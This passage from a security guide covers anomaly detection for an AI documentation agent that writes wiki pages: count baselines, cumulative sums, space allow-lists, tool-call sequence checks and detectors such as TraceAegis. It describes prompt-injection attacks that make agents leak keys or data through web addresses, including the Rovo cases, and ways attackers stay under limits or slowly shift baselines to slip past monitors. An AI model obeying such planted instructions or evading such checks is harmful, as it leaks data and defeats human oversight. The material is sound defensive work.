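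The expected count should also depend on the number of tickets. Tokars and colleagues got better results when they adjusted each count for the total number of patients that day. For the documentation agent, the owner can multiply today's tickets by the usual number of pages per ticket, so a day with twice the usual number of tickets has an expected count of 24. This works well when a software release or product fault brings in more tickets, but outsiders can send tickets too. Someone who submits 200 harmless tickets before the malicious one raises the expected count and hides the extra pages. The owner should therefore keep an unadjusted limit as well.

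### Why the pages come in bursts

The Poisson distribution is the simplest model for a daily count. It assumes that pages appear independently and at a constant average rate, so its variance equals its mean. The documentation agent's daily count has a mean of 12 and a variance of 36, three times the variance of a Poisson distribution with that mean.

Agents break both assumptions. One request can start a long run of model calls and tool calls, as *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) explains, so a single sentence from an engineer can produce ten pages. Most of the coding agents in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* began by reading and exploring and later moved on to writing and executing, so writes cluster within a run. The rate also changes from day to day. It rises when a product release brings a batch of notes or a faulty update brings many tickets, and falls when half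 the support team is on holiday.

The negative binomial distribution allows for this. One way to derive it is to let the Poisson rate vary at random from day to day. Its variance is the mean plus an extra term, in the form used by *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025):

variance = μ + μ² / r

where μ is the mean and r measures how even the counts are. A small r means strong bursts, and as r grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. For the documentation agent, r = 144 / (36 − 12) = 6.

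### Two models and four limits

The Poisson probability of exactly k pages in a day is e to the power of minus the mean, times the mean to the power k, divided by k factorial:

P(X = k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

The negative binomial probability is the number of ways of choosing k items from k + r − 1, times p to the power r, times 1 − p to the power k:

P(X = k) = C(k + r − 1, k) × p^r × (1 − p)^k

where p = r / (r + μ), which is 6/18 or 1/3 for this agent. To find how often the agent would reach a limit in normal work, the owner adds up the probabilities of all smaller counts and subtracts the total from 1. A spreadsheet can do this with built-in functions.

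Someone who assumed a Poisson distribution would take the standard deviation to be the square root of 12, about 3.5. Three standard deviations above the mean is 22.4, so the alert would come at 23 pages. Under the Poisson model, about 0.3% of working days would have 23 or more pages, so the owner would expect an alert every year or two. Under the negative binomial model, the figure is about 5.7%, or roughly one day in 18, so the owner would get an alert nearly every month.

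AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. For sudden bursts of tool calls, it suggests an initial threshold of three times the baseline rate. AWS chose these numbers to catch runaway costs, but they are a reasonable starting point for page creation too.

| Alert at | Reason for the number | Share of normal days, Poisson | Share of normal days, negative binomial | One false alert in about |
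|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 pages | Mean plus three Poisson standard deviations | 0.3% | 5.7% | 18 working days |
| 24 pages | Mean plus two observed standard deviations | 0.15% | 4.5% | 22 working days |
| 30 pages | Mean plus three observed standard deviations | 0.001% | 1.0% | 100 working days |
| 36 pages | Three times the mean | Under 0.0001% | 0.2% | 530 working days |

The last column uses the negative binomial model. A limit of 30 would raise two or three false alerts a year for one agent, which is manageable, but a company with hundreds of agents would get hundreds of them. Even at 30, the textbook rule is too optimistic. In a normal distribution, only about 0.13% of values lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, but this agent would exceed that level about seven times as often.

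The owner can't read a 1% limit straight from a 50-day log, because a day that unusual occurs on average only once in 100 days. A model can estimate the limit, but the owner needs to check the model against the log. The negative binomial model predicts about three days with 23 or more pages in 50 days, while the Poisson model predicts about one such day every 300 to 350 days. Two or three such days in the log would be enough to reject the Poisson model.

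Part of the variance may also have a known cause. Suppose that ten of the 50 days fell in release weeks and averaged 20 pages, while the other 40 averaged 10, which gives the same total of 600. The difference between the two groups accounts for 16 of the variance of 36, leaving 20 within the groups. For an ordinary day, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 20, the 1% limit falls from 30 to 23. A limit of 23 would have raised too many false alerts on the combined data, but it is reasonable for ordinary days. An attacker could then create seven fewer pages on those days without triggering an alert. Release weeks would need a limit of about 32, although ten days is little data for estimating it.

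### A limit based on the median

Means and standard deviations are sensitive to a few extreme days. Suppose the agent once created 200 pages instead of 12 because the team was moving old documents into the wiki that day. The mean would rise from 12 to nearly 16, the standard deviation from 6 to about 27, and the three-standard-deviation limit from 30 to about 97. An attacker could then create 90 pages in a day without triggering an alert.

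A limit based on the median is much more stable. The owner finds the median count, takes each day's distance from it, and finds the median of those distances:

limit = median + 3 × 1.48 × median distance

Multiplying the median distance by 1.48 makes it comparable with a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. If the documentation agent's median is 11 pages and its median distance is 4, the limit is 28.8, so the alert comes at 29 pages, one below the limit calculated from the mean. The 200-page day barely affects the median-based limit because it counts only as one more day above the median.

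If an agent creates pages on fewer than half of its days, its median and median distance are both 0, so every page would raise an alert. Tokars and colleagues had a similar problem with rare illnesses, where a tiny standard deviation made a single patient look alarming. They set a minimum standard deviation, and raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 improved detection in both of their datasets. A minimum would also work for the median distance.

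The median also does not reflect real but infrequent peaks, such as release weeks, unless the owner separates them first. For the documentation agent, it is practical to set the limit from the mean and check it against one based on the median. If the two limits are far apart, somebody should look at the extreme days before trusting either.

### Catching a sustained rise

An attacker who knows or guesses the daily limit can stay below it. If a hijacked agent creates 21 pages every day, it never reaches 30, but it adds 45 unwanted pages in a five-day week. A cumulative sum can detect this. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954 for factory inspection, and it works by carrying each day's excess over to the next:

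S = max(0, previous S + today's count − 15)

The alarm goes off when S rises above 30. An ordinary day of 12 pages reduces S by 3, but never below zero, so quiet weeks don't delay the alarm in a later attack. At 21 pages a day, S grows by 6 each day. Starting from zero, it reaches 30 on the fifth day and sets off the alarm on the sixth, when it reaches 36.

The reference value, 15, is the daily count at which S neither rises nor falls. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting it halfway between the normal mean and the raised mean that the chart should detect. With 15, the chart detects a rise from 12 to 18 pages sooner than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms. A lower reference value would detect smaller rises better but large ones more slowly.

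The reference value is half a standard deviation above the agent's mean, and the alarm level is 5 standard deviations. According to tables published by the statistical software company SAS, a chart with these settings raises a false alarm after 931 days on average if the mean stays at its normal level. If the mean rises to 15 pages a day, the average time to an alarm is 38 days. It is about 10 days at 18 pages and 5.75 days at 21 pages, close to the six in the example. The tables are for normally distributed data, but the agent's data is skewed and has more large counts, so false alarms will come sooner, probably after one or two years of working days instead of nearly four.

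Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, describe a version for negative binomial counts that German public health officials can use. For each day, it divides the probability of the count in an outbreak by its probability in normal times, then adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. In one example, they looked for a doubling of salmonella cases and chose the alarm level so that the chance of a false alarm within a year was below 10%. The documentation agent's owner could set the level in a similar way, by simulating a few thousand years of normal page counts.

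A release week at 20 pages a day would take S from 0 to 25 by Friday, and a second such week would set off the alarm, so the owner can use a higher reference value in release weeks. A single day with many harmless new pages also leaves S high for some time, because S falls by only about 3 a day afterwards. Whoever explains that day's count should reset S to zero and record why.

### An agent with no history

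When the documentation agent was new, its owner did not yet have 50 days of activity to learn from. The owner could have borrowed a baseline, set limits in advance, supervised the agent closely, or combined all three.

The owner of a new agent can borrow a baseline from similar agents, then blend in the new agent's own data. Pillar Security recommends keeping a baseline for each class of agent as well as for each individual agent. Suppose the company's other writing agents average 20 pages a day, and the owner gives that figure the weight of ten days. If the new agent averages 11 pages a day over its first five days, the estimate is (10 × 20 + 5 × 11) / 15 = 17. If it averages 12 over its first 50 days, the estimate is 13.3, and the borrowed figure has little effect. The method depends on the other agents being similar, so coding agents would be a poor guide to one that writes help pages.

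A declared limit is based on the agent's purpose. Before launch, the support team might state that the agent should create one page per session and no more than 20 a day. The team may guess badly, but an alert would still show that the agent was doing something its owners hadn't planned.

During a supervised start, a person approves every page for the first two weeks. At 12 pages a day, that means about 120 approvals. This protects the wiki while the alerts are still weak and gives the owner a baseline of pages that a person has reviewed.

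Salmon and colleagues describe a statistical method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that needs only the seven previous counts. For a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6, it would set the 1% limit at about 26 pages. They point out that the method doesn't calculate a proper prediction interval. Seven days give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation, and a standard correction for this raises the limit to about 32.

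### Drift and changes to the agent

Normal work changes over time. If the company's customers doubled and the agent averaged 24 pages a day, with the same burstiness, it would reach the old limit of 30 on more than a quarter of days. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* lists a baseline fixed at deployment among common mistakes, because such a baseline will eventually flag every day. AWS advises collecting two to four weeks of data before turning on detection, then using a rolling baseline, in which new days replace old ones. It recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

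Ten or twenty working days of data are enough to start with, but 50 give a more certain limit. One week, with only five working days, is too short to show how release weeks differ from ordinary ones. The monitoring software may also restrict how much data the baseline can use. CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, can learn a band of expected values, but according to an AWS blog post, it trains on at most two weeks of data. A customer who wanted a monthly window for a stable agent would have to calculate the baseline separately.

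A new model, prompt or set of tools can invalidate the old baseline. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on healthy runs of an agent using Qwen 2.5, then tested it on an agent with the same tasks and tools but using Llama 3.1. The monitor scored a failed run above a healthy one with probability 0.527, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy runs of the Llama agent raised that probability to 0.885. Dubey's monitor looked for failures rather than attacks, and it used dozens of measurements at each step, so a simple page count may be less sensitive to a change of model. But a new model that splits each long answer into two pages would double the count by itself.

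The owner should therefore start a new baseline at each such change. The log records the version with every action, so the owner can easily select only the days since the change. Before launch, the company can also run the new version on the last 50 days of tickets in a copy of the wiki to get a first estimate of the new mean within hours.

Replacing the baseline can briefly leave an agent without an alert. AWS advises customers who want to retrain CloudWatch's detector manually to delete it and create another. AWS's *Create Anomaly Detection Alarm* says the new band of expected values can take up to three hours to appear and up to two weeks to become accurate. Until the band appears, CloudWatch treats the data as missing, and some alarm settings then keep the alarm in its previous state. A fixed limit of 30 pages would provide an alert in the meantime.

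### When the baseline absorbs the attack

An attack can gradually raise a rolling baseline until the attack looks normal. Suppose the owner recalculates the mean every day from the previous ten working days and sets the reference value of the cumulative sum 3 above it. A hijacked agent starts creating 21 pages a day. On the first day S rises by 6, as before. But each attack day added to the baseline raises the mean by 0.9, so S then rises by 5.1, 4.2, 3.3 and progressively less. It reaches 23.1 on the seventh day and then starts to fall, so the alarm never goes off. After ten days the mean is 21. If the standard deviation is still 6, the daily limit has risen from 30 to 39, so the attacker can create more pages in a single day without exceeding it.

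Some products make this more likely by default. According to Elementary's *exclude_detection_period_from_training*, its data-monitoring software includes the values being tested in the data used to set the expected range, unless the customer changes a setting. CloudWatch lets customers choose how quickly its model adapts, and AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* warns that a faster setting makes the model more likely to treat a real, lasting change as normal.

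One remedy is to leave the most recent days out of the baseline. Tokars and colleagues excluded the two days before the day under test, a standard precaution in case an outbreak has already begun. Doing the same in the example above would bring S to 30.6 on the sixth day, just enough for an alarm. Salmon and colleagues describe a more cautious method that excludes the last 26 weeks. That may suit diseases with years of records, but few agents keep the same model and prompt for that long.

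The owner should also exclude any day under investigation from the baseline. When the cumulative sum raises an alarm, the exclusion should go back to when S was last at zero, because the suspicious period probably began just after that. The days go back into the baseline if the investigation finds a harmless cause that is likely to recur, and stay out if it finds an attack. In CloudWatch, the owner can set time ranges to exclude from training.

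Removing every high day automatically would be a mistake, because each removal lowers the mean and standard deviation. That lowers the limit, so more harmless days count as anomalies. AWS notes that the strictest outlier filter in CloudWatch can suppress legitimate spikes. The outbreak method that Salmon and colleagues recommend for routine use keeps unusual past counts but gives them less weight. A later refinement made this reduction less drastic because the original method had also shrunk the variance too far.

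These measures don't stop an attacker who raises the count by one page every few weeks. Dubey found that slow drift away from the agent's goal got past every monitor that looked for surprising steps, because each step was predictable from the ones before it. To catch slow drift in page counts, the owner can keep the last baseline that a person approved and compare the rolling baseline with it. If the rolling mean moves from 12 to 15, somebody should find out why before the limits rise too. The approved baseline may include an attack that began before the records did, so it is worth reading a sample of the 600 pages before approving it.

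### Alert limits and hard caps

An alert limit notifies a person but lets the agent keep working, so the agent can create hundreds of pages before anyone opens the alert. A hard cap makes the wiki or the gateway refuse further pages. Alerts may also depend on someone being present. For example, Boomi's detection starts when the customer logs in to its control panel, and it doesn't send active alerts while the panel is inactive.

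A cap can be much higher than an alert limit because it is meant to limit damage, not to find every suspicious day. With an alert at 30 pages and a cap of 60, the negative binomial model predicts that normal work would hit the cap about once in a million days. The model doesn't cover planned migrations, so normal work will hit the cap more often than that. A second cap of, say, ten pages in ten minutes would slow a burst and give someone time to respond to the alert.

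The cap has to be enforced outside the agent, because a hidden instruction might override a line in the prompt telling the agent to create no more than 60 pages. The agent's account also mustn't have permission to change the cap. AWS recommends automatically cutting off an agent's credentials when an anomaly is severe enough. That also protects against actions other than page creation, but a false alarm then stops all of the agent's work.

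An attacker could also use the cap to disrupt the support team, by planting an instruction to write 60 useless pages early in the morning so that the agent could not document anything else that day. For help pages, a lost day of documentation does less harm than several hundred malicious pages. When the team plans a migration, a named person can tell whoever watches the alerts and raise the cap for one day, after which it returns to 60 automatically.

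## Setting a baseline for where the agent acts and in what order

The owner also needs a baseline for the spaces the agent writes in, the pages it creates there and the order of its tool calls, because a limit on page counts won't catch a page created in the wrong place. If the documentation agent creates its usual 12 pages but puts one of them in the Finance space, every count is still normal.

### Declared and learned lists of spaces

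The owner can list the spaces the agent should use, or have software collect them from the log. A declared list is based on the agent's purpose. This agent documents tickets and releases, so its owner might list Support and Releases. A learned list contains every space the agent used during the baseline period, which here also includes Team Docs.

The two lists are worth comparing before any alerts are turned on. The 30 pages in Team Docs could be a legitimate use that the owner forgot, one engineer's habit, or an attack that began before monitoring started. If the declared list includes a space where the agent has never written, the agent may not need access to it.

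A learned list needs enough history to include the spaces the agent uses less often. Team Docs receives 5% of the pages. If each page had an independent 5% chance of going there, a list learned from one day's 12 pages would miss Team Docs 54% of the time, and a list learned from a week's 60 pages would miss it about 5% of the time. If a space receives 1% of the pages, a list learned from 60 pages would miss it 55% of the time, and a list learned from 600 pages would miss it 0.2% of the time.

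A learned list also shouldn't grow without approval. If the software adds each new space automatically, only the first malicious page in Finance will raise an alert. Both lists should use the wiki's internal identifier for each space, because an administrator can rename a space and someone else can give a new one a familiar name. The check should also cover moved pages, or a thief with the agent's credential could avoid an alert by creating a page in Support and then moving it to Finance.

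### What 600 pages without one in Finance can show

None of the agent's 600 pages went to Finance, but that doesn't mean its normal rate there is exactly zero. If a share p of its pages went to Finance in the long run, the chance of seeing none in n pages would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three gives the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 600 pages, p is 3/600, or 0.5%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no Finance pages in the log would be less than 5%, so the owner can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

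The rule works only if each page is an independent choice of space, but one request can produce ten pages in the same space. If the 600 pages came from only 200 requests, a safer limit would be 3/200, or 1.5%. The rule also can't predict future behavior if the agent's job changes.

### One page in Finance or ten more in Support

At 12 pages a day, a rate of 0.5% would mean one Finance page about every 17 working days. The negative binomial model predicts at least ten pages more than the average on about one normal day in 14. The log alone is therefore not enough to conclude that a Finance page is much more unusual than ten extra pages in Support.

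But the owner also knows that the agent has no reason to write in Finance. Suppose that, on this basis, the owner expects a legitimate page there about once in 250 working days. Suppose also that attacks occur on 2% of days, and that each of the two signs would appear in one attack out of five. The formula for precision then gives these results:

| Sign | Share of normal days with the sign | Precision of an alert |
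|---|---|---|
| At least ten extra pages | 7.2% | 5% |
| A page in Finance, at the highest rate the log allows | 5.8% | 7% |
| A page in Finance, at one day in 250 | 0.4% | 51% |

The Finance alert is strong only if the owner is right about the agent's job. If the support team writes a help page for the finance department every month, the alert loses most of its value. This is a good reason to have someone declare the list instead of relying on the log.

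A page in Finance can also do more damage than ten unnecessary help pages. If it gives false bank details for a supplier, an employee might pay an attacker, while the help pages would mostly waste people's time.

### Audience, overwriting and links

A page in an expected space can still be suspicious. The owner should record who can read it, especially whether it is public on the web. If a hijacked agent copies internal notes into a public page in Support, it leaks them without making a web request. A useful rule is to alert when a new page has a wider audience than the pages the agent read to write it. The rule should also cover later permission changes, because an attacker could create a private page and publish it the next day.

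An agent that overwrites other people's work can destroy information or replace correct instructions with harmful ones. The documentation agent has no editing tool, so any edit under its account suggests a stolen credential or an unreported change to its tools. For an agent that can edit, the log should include the author of the previous version and the amount of text removed. These details help distinguish a routine correction to the agent's own draft from an unusual change, such as deleting half of a colleague's payroll page. Staff can restore the text from the wiki's version history, but some readers may already have followed the harmful instructions.

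Employees tend to trust their own wiki, so its links to outside sites matter. In the hijacked session, the page in Team Docs linked to the attacker's site. Software can extract the links from the page's body, ignore those to the company's own domains and check the rest against those the agent has used before.

A combination of these attributes can be more informative than any one of them. A page in Team Docs is uncommon and an outside link may be ordinary, but the two together might never have occurred. But three spaces, three levels of audience, and yes-or-no answers for overwriting and outside links give 36 combinations. Many will be missing from 600 pages, so harmless pages will keep producing new combinations. The owner should choose a few dangerous combinations in advance, such as a public page based on internal notes.

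### A table of transitions

A sequence baseline describes which tool calls usually follow one another. Suppose the owner takes 100 of the documentation agent's sessions, each starting with "read ticket". In 60, the agent searches the wiki and creates a page. In 25, it also opens a URL after the search. In 10, it searches twice before creating the page, and in 5, it opens a URL before searching. The table counts each transition from one call to the next, with searches of the Finance space in a separate column.

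| Current call | Then search wiki | Then search Finance | Then open URL | Then create page | Then end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Search wiki | 10 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Search Finance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open URL | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Create page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Dividing a count by its row total gives the probability of that transition. After searching the wiki, for example, the agent creates a page 75 times out of 110, or 68% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of all the transitions in a session gives the session's score.

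A transition with a count of zero would make the whole score zero, even if the session were harmless, so analysts commonly add 1 to every cell first. The usual session, "read ticket, search wiki, create page", then has a probability of 0.58. The session "read ticket, search Finance, open URL", which has never occurred, has a probability of about 1 in 18,000. Longer sessions get lower scores because they have more steps, so software usually compares the average log probability per step.

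Most of that difference comes from the Finance space, not the order of the actions. If the log recorded the Finance search as an ordinary wiki search, the session's probability would be about 1 in 170. At 12 sessions a day, a harmless session with its actions in that order would occur about every 14 working days.

The order of an agent's actions is a noisier signal than where it acts because an agent can do the same job in many ways. It may search again if the first query finds nothing, retry a failed call, or open a link before or after searching. Four tools allow 1,024 sequences of five calls, while this agent writes in only three spaces. The hijacked session contains two transitions missing from the table, from one URL to another and from one new page to another. But a harmless session would contain both if the ticket had two links and the engineer asked for two pages.

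### TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) groups tools that can be called in either order. The system, built by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, needs only gateway logs that record each tool's inputs, outputs and position in the session. It doesn't use the agent's internal reasoning.

One of their examples is a clinic agent that looks up symptom keywords, asks a tool to recommend departments, and then gets a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may contact orthopaedics or psychiatry first. The system learns from harmless sessions in three steps:

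1. It gives each tool a level, starting with the earliest position where the tool appears in any session. Tools that appear in both orders move to the same level. A change in one session can affect others that use the same tools, so the system repeats this until the levels stop changing. In the clinic, the keyword lookup is on level 1, the recommendation on level 2 and the checklists on level 3.
2. It splits each session into short paths that follow the levels. The patient's session becomes one path that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. With 18 departments, there are 306 ordered ways to visit two of them, but only 18 short paths.
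3. A language model turns each path into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and then combines similar rules, for example into "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

The system then checks new sessions for two kinds of anomaly. A structural anomaly is a path that never occurred in the harmless sessions, such as getting a department's checklist before looking up the symptoms. A semantic anomaly follows a familiar path but doesn't make sense, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. A language model looks for semantic anomalies by comparing the session's details with the rules.

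Liu and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they generated 1,300 harmless sessions and 300 abnormal ones, half structural and half semantic. Some of the structural anomalies came from users who asked the agent to search for sensitive files, and others came from tool results containing commands to ignore its instructions. For the semantic anomalies, they made the clinic's tool recommend psychiatry for back pain, or told the purchasing agent to send the equipment division a request for a service.

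They compared the system with the same language models judging sessions without it. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect), which combine precision with recall, the share of abnormal sessions detected.

| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
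| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |

With every model, the system found all 150 structural anomalies in purchasing, where the workflow is a strict tree. It found between 64 and 130 of the 150 semantic anomalies, depending on the model. In the clinic, it found at least 137 of the 150 anomalies in each class. The levels mattered more than the rules. Removing the levels lowered DeepSeek-V3's clinic score from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the rules lowered it only to 0.908.

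The researchers also tried the system at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's red team, employees who attack its systems to test them, planted hidden instructions in a configuration file the agent would read. In one attack, the agent wrote its report before running the checks the report was supposed to include. In another, it ran a script that opened an outside connection. The system detected 132 of 140 altered sequences, or 94.3%. The researchers also found 14 clearly malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses. They don't report how many harmless sessions the system flagged at the company.

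These results don't show how well the system would work in daily use. Abbasi and colleagues note that about half the benchmark's test sessions were abnormal and that they didn't test the system on a second benchmark. The published precision and accuracy imply that the best-scoring versions flagged about 10 of 300 harmless clinic sessions (3.3%) and 18 of 300 harmless purchasing sessions (6%). If only 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would fall from 97% to 37% in the clinic and from 94% to 24% in purchasing. At 12 sessions a day, the documentation agent would produce two to four false alerts a week.

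All three agents also followed fairly fixed workflows, which makes a change of order easier to detect. The documentation agent's workflow is more flexible. From its 100 sessions, the system would put "search wiki" and "open URL" on the same level, because they appear in both orders, and "create page" on the next. The hijacked session would then split into "read ticket, search wiki, create page" and "read ticket, open URL, create page". Both paths are familiar, so the session would pass the structural check. The system would detect the hijack only if the language model flagged that a ticket about blank exports gives no reason to search for "deployment key".

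Mistakes in the training data also persist, because new sessions can add relationships between tools but can't remove old ones. If an attack went unnoticed among the harmless sessions, the baseline would accept its order of tool calls until the owner relearned the baseline without the attack.

### Detectors that learn from other features

Other detectors turn each session into a set of numbers and learn which values are normal. In their review of anomaly detection, Wang and colleagues distinguish this approach from tests for a fixed pattern in the current session, such as an agent repeating the same calls without progress. They put language models that judge a session against its task in a separate category.

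*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. A network trained on normal sessions reconstructs similar ones well, so a large error suggests an anomaly. One network uses figures such as the number of tools used and the duration of each agent's run, another uses the text the language model wrote, and a third combines the two. This approach suits a company that has plenty of normal sessions but no recorded attacks. However, the system looks for many kinds of failure, so an alert may mean that the model made something up rather than that someone hijacked the agent.

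A detector trained on labelled attacks can learn to tell attacked sessions from harmless ones. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained several detectors on 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a short code for the arguments scored an attacked session above a harmless one with probability 0.64. With the content of the arguments and responses, the probability rose to 0.89, and a simpler method based on decision trees reached 0.975. The content was more revealing because the attacks mostly changed what the calls contained, not which tools the agent used.

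Zavrak also found that an easy test can make a weak detector look good. When the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the detector that did not use content scored 0.898 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools belonged to which task. Even the stricter results may be somewhat optimistic, because the attacked sessions came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector could have learned to recognise that one model's typical behaviour.

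The order of tool calls adds information when the tools are familiar. On the AgentDrift collection, Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that used the number of calls to each tool and general features such as session length. It scored an attacked session above a harmless one with probability 0.879. For a neural network that also used the order of the calls, this probability was 0.936. But when the researchers hid all the tool names, the network's probability fell to 0.674 and its false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A company that renames its tools could get many false alerts. Hiding a random fifth of the names during training largely prevented the rise in false positives and kept the rate between 5% and 7%.

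Such a detector also needs to be trained on sessions from the agent it will monitor. The network trained on AgentDrift scored 0.513, close to chance, on AgentDojo, a collection of sessions from other agents. When trained on other AgentDojo sessions, it scored 0.840. The documentation agent's owner would be unwise to use a detector trained elsewhere without first testing it on the agent's own sessions.

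Speed is less of an obstacle. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports that a small neural network can check an agent's plan in 32 milliseconds, fast enough to finish before the agent acts. The network achieved F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on balanced test sets. Advani also reports recall of 0.86 to 0.92 on outside datasets, but Abbasi and colleagues point out that these datasets contained no harmless sessions, so they can't be used to measure how often the network would raise a false alarm.

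### Refusing a write instead of reporting it

Once the list of expected spaces is complete, the wiki should let the agent's account create pages only in those spaces. The owner then doesn't need to detect pages in Finance, because the agent can't create them. Like the hard cap on page counts, this restriction works even if nobody reads an alert in time. It would not have blocked any of the 600 pages the agent created during the 50 days.

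Enforcing the restriction in the wiki is better than enforcing it only at the gateway, because anyone who steals the agent's credential can bypass the gateway. If the wiki can't restrict an account by space, the gateway can still compare the target of each call with the list. The restriction should also cover reading. An agent that never needs Finance pages shouldn't be able to search them, since it could copy what it finds into a permitted space or a web address.

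Refused attempts should still trigger an alert. If the documentation agent tries to write to the Finance space, someone may have planted an instruction in a ticket. The model may also respond to the refusal by trying another space, so the runtime should pause the session until a person reviews it.

Team Docs is a harder case because the agent uses it legitimately but rarely. Blocking it would have stopped 30 pages in 50 days, or only three a week, so a person could approve each one before the wiki publishes it. If approval takes too long, the owner can allow the pages and set alerts for unusual attributes, such as outside links.

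Some systems block actions based on the agent's behaviour as well as the action's target. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes one that blocks an action if it doesn't fit known legitimate sessions. For each argument in a call, the system records whether it came from the user's request or from something the agent read, and whether that source was trusted. It might block the malicious page in Team Docs because the space's name came from a customer's ticket, not from the engineer. Web addresses are harder to judge this way, because the harmless link to the product manual also came from the ticket.

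Unusual order alone is a poor reason to refuse an action. At the false positive rates implied by the TraceAegis benchmark, automatic refusal would stop two to four legitimate documentation sessions a week. If the monitor sent alerts instead, each false positive would take someone a few minutes to check.

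## Flagging unfamiliar web addresses

The documentation agent writes in only three spaces, but it opens pages on hundreds of domains, and any new ticket may link to a domain it hasn't visited before. Its owner can quickly list the acceptable spaces, but nobody can list every acceptable web address, so the owner also needs ways to judge unlisted addresses.

The page at a web address may contain hostile instructions, and the request for that page can carry private data out of the company. People tend to overlook the second risk because opening a page seems like reading, not sending. When an agent requests collect.example/log?data=1234, the server receives the whole address, including the domain (collect.example), the path (/log) and the query (data=1234). OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly keep a log of the addresses visitors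 request. If a hidden instruction makes the agent put the deployment key after the equals sign, the attacker can read the key in that log, even if the server returns an error instead of a page.

The user may see no sign of either problem. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed links, fetching a page's title, description and text as soon as a user mentioned the address. They hid instructions in this material, and the user asked only for a summary. In 480 runs, the agent sent private data to the researchers' server about 89% of the time. Safety checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful leaks because the answer was a harmless summary.

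The 89% figure probably overstates the risk for a well-built product, because the agent used a small model, the secret was already in the text the model was reading, and nothing filtered the web page first. But a better model wouldn't make the final answer a better place to look for leaks, since the data leaves in the web request.

According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the blog's author reported this kind of leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023, but OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it. Microsoft fixed the same problem in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing the chat from loading images.

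### The Rovo leak and RovoBlast

Rovo is Atlassian's AI assistant, which can search Jira, Confluence and any outside services the customer has connected. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, shows how Rovo can leak data through a web address it opens. A user uploads a planning guide that contains a hidden instruction and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's site and opens that address. The attacker then reads the tickets and documents in the site's log.

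The leak was possible because Rovo could open, without approval, web addresses it had composed itself. Turning off web search for the whole organisation made no difference because that setting didn't remove the tool that opens pages. When the user reopened the chat later, it showed Rovo's suggestions for the tickets but no trace of the request, so a reviewer who relied on chat histories would have missed the leak.

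PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News disagrees because the user still has to give Rovo the malicious file and ask it to do something, although the leak then needs no separate approval. It also cautions that only PromptArmor has reported the finding about web search.

PromptArmor told Atlassian about the problem on 23 May and received a case number two days later. It followed up on 4 June and 29 July, got no further reply, and then published its findings. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of 8 August. In a statement for SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, Atlassian said it was helping customers set up protective controls and investing in additional solutions, and it advised them to check that content comes from a trusted source. It named no specific fix for the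 leak through uploaded files. Customers should assume that data can still leak this way until a test with harmless data shows otherwise.

The SecurityWeek article was about another flaw in Rovo, which Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes. The attacker put instructions in a link to Rovo itself. When a signed-in user clicked the link, Rovo loaded the instructions into its chat and followed them with that user's permissions. Atlassian fixed this flaw on its own servers on 8 July, and the person who reported it confirmed the fix. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks later, and neither firm has said whether the July change affected the route through uploaded files. Neither reported any use of its technique against a real organisation.

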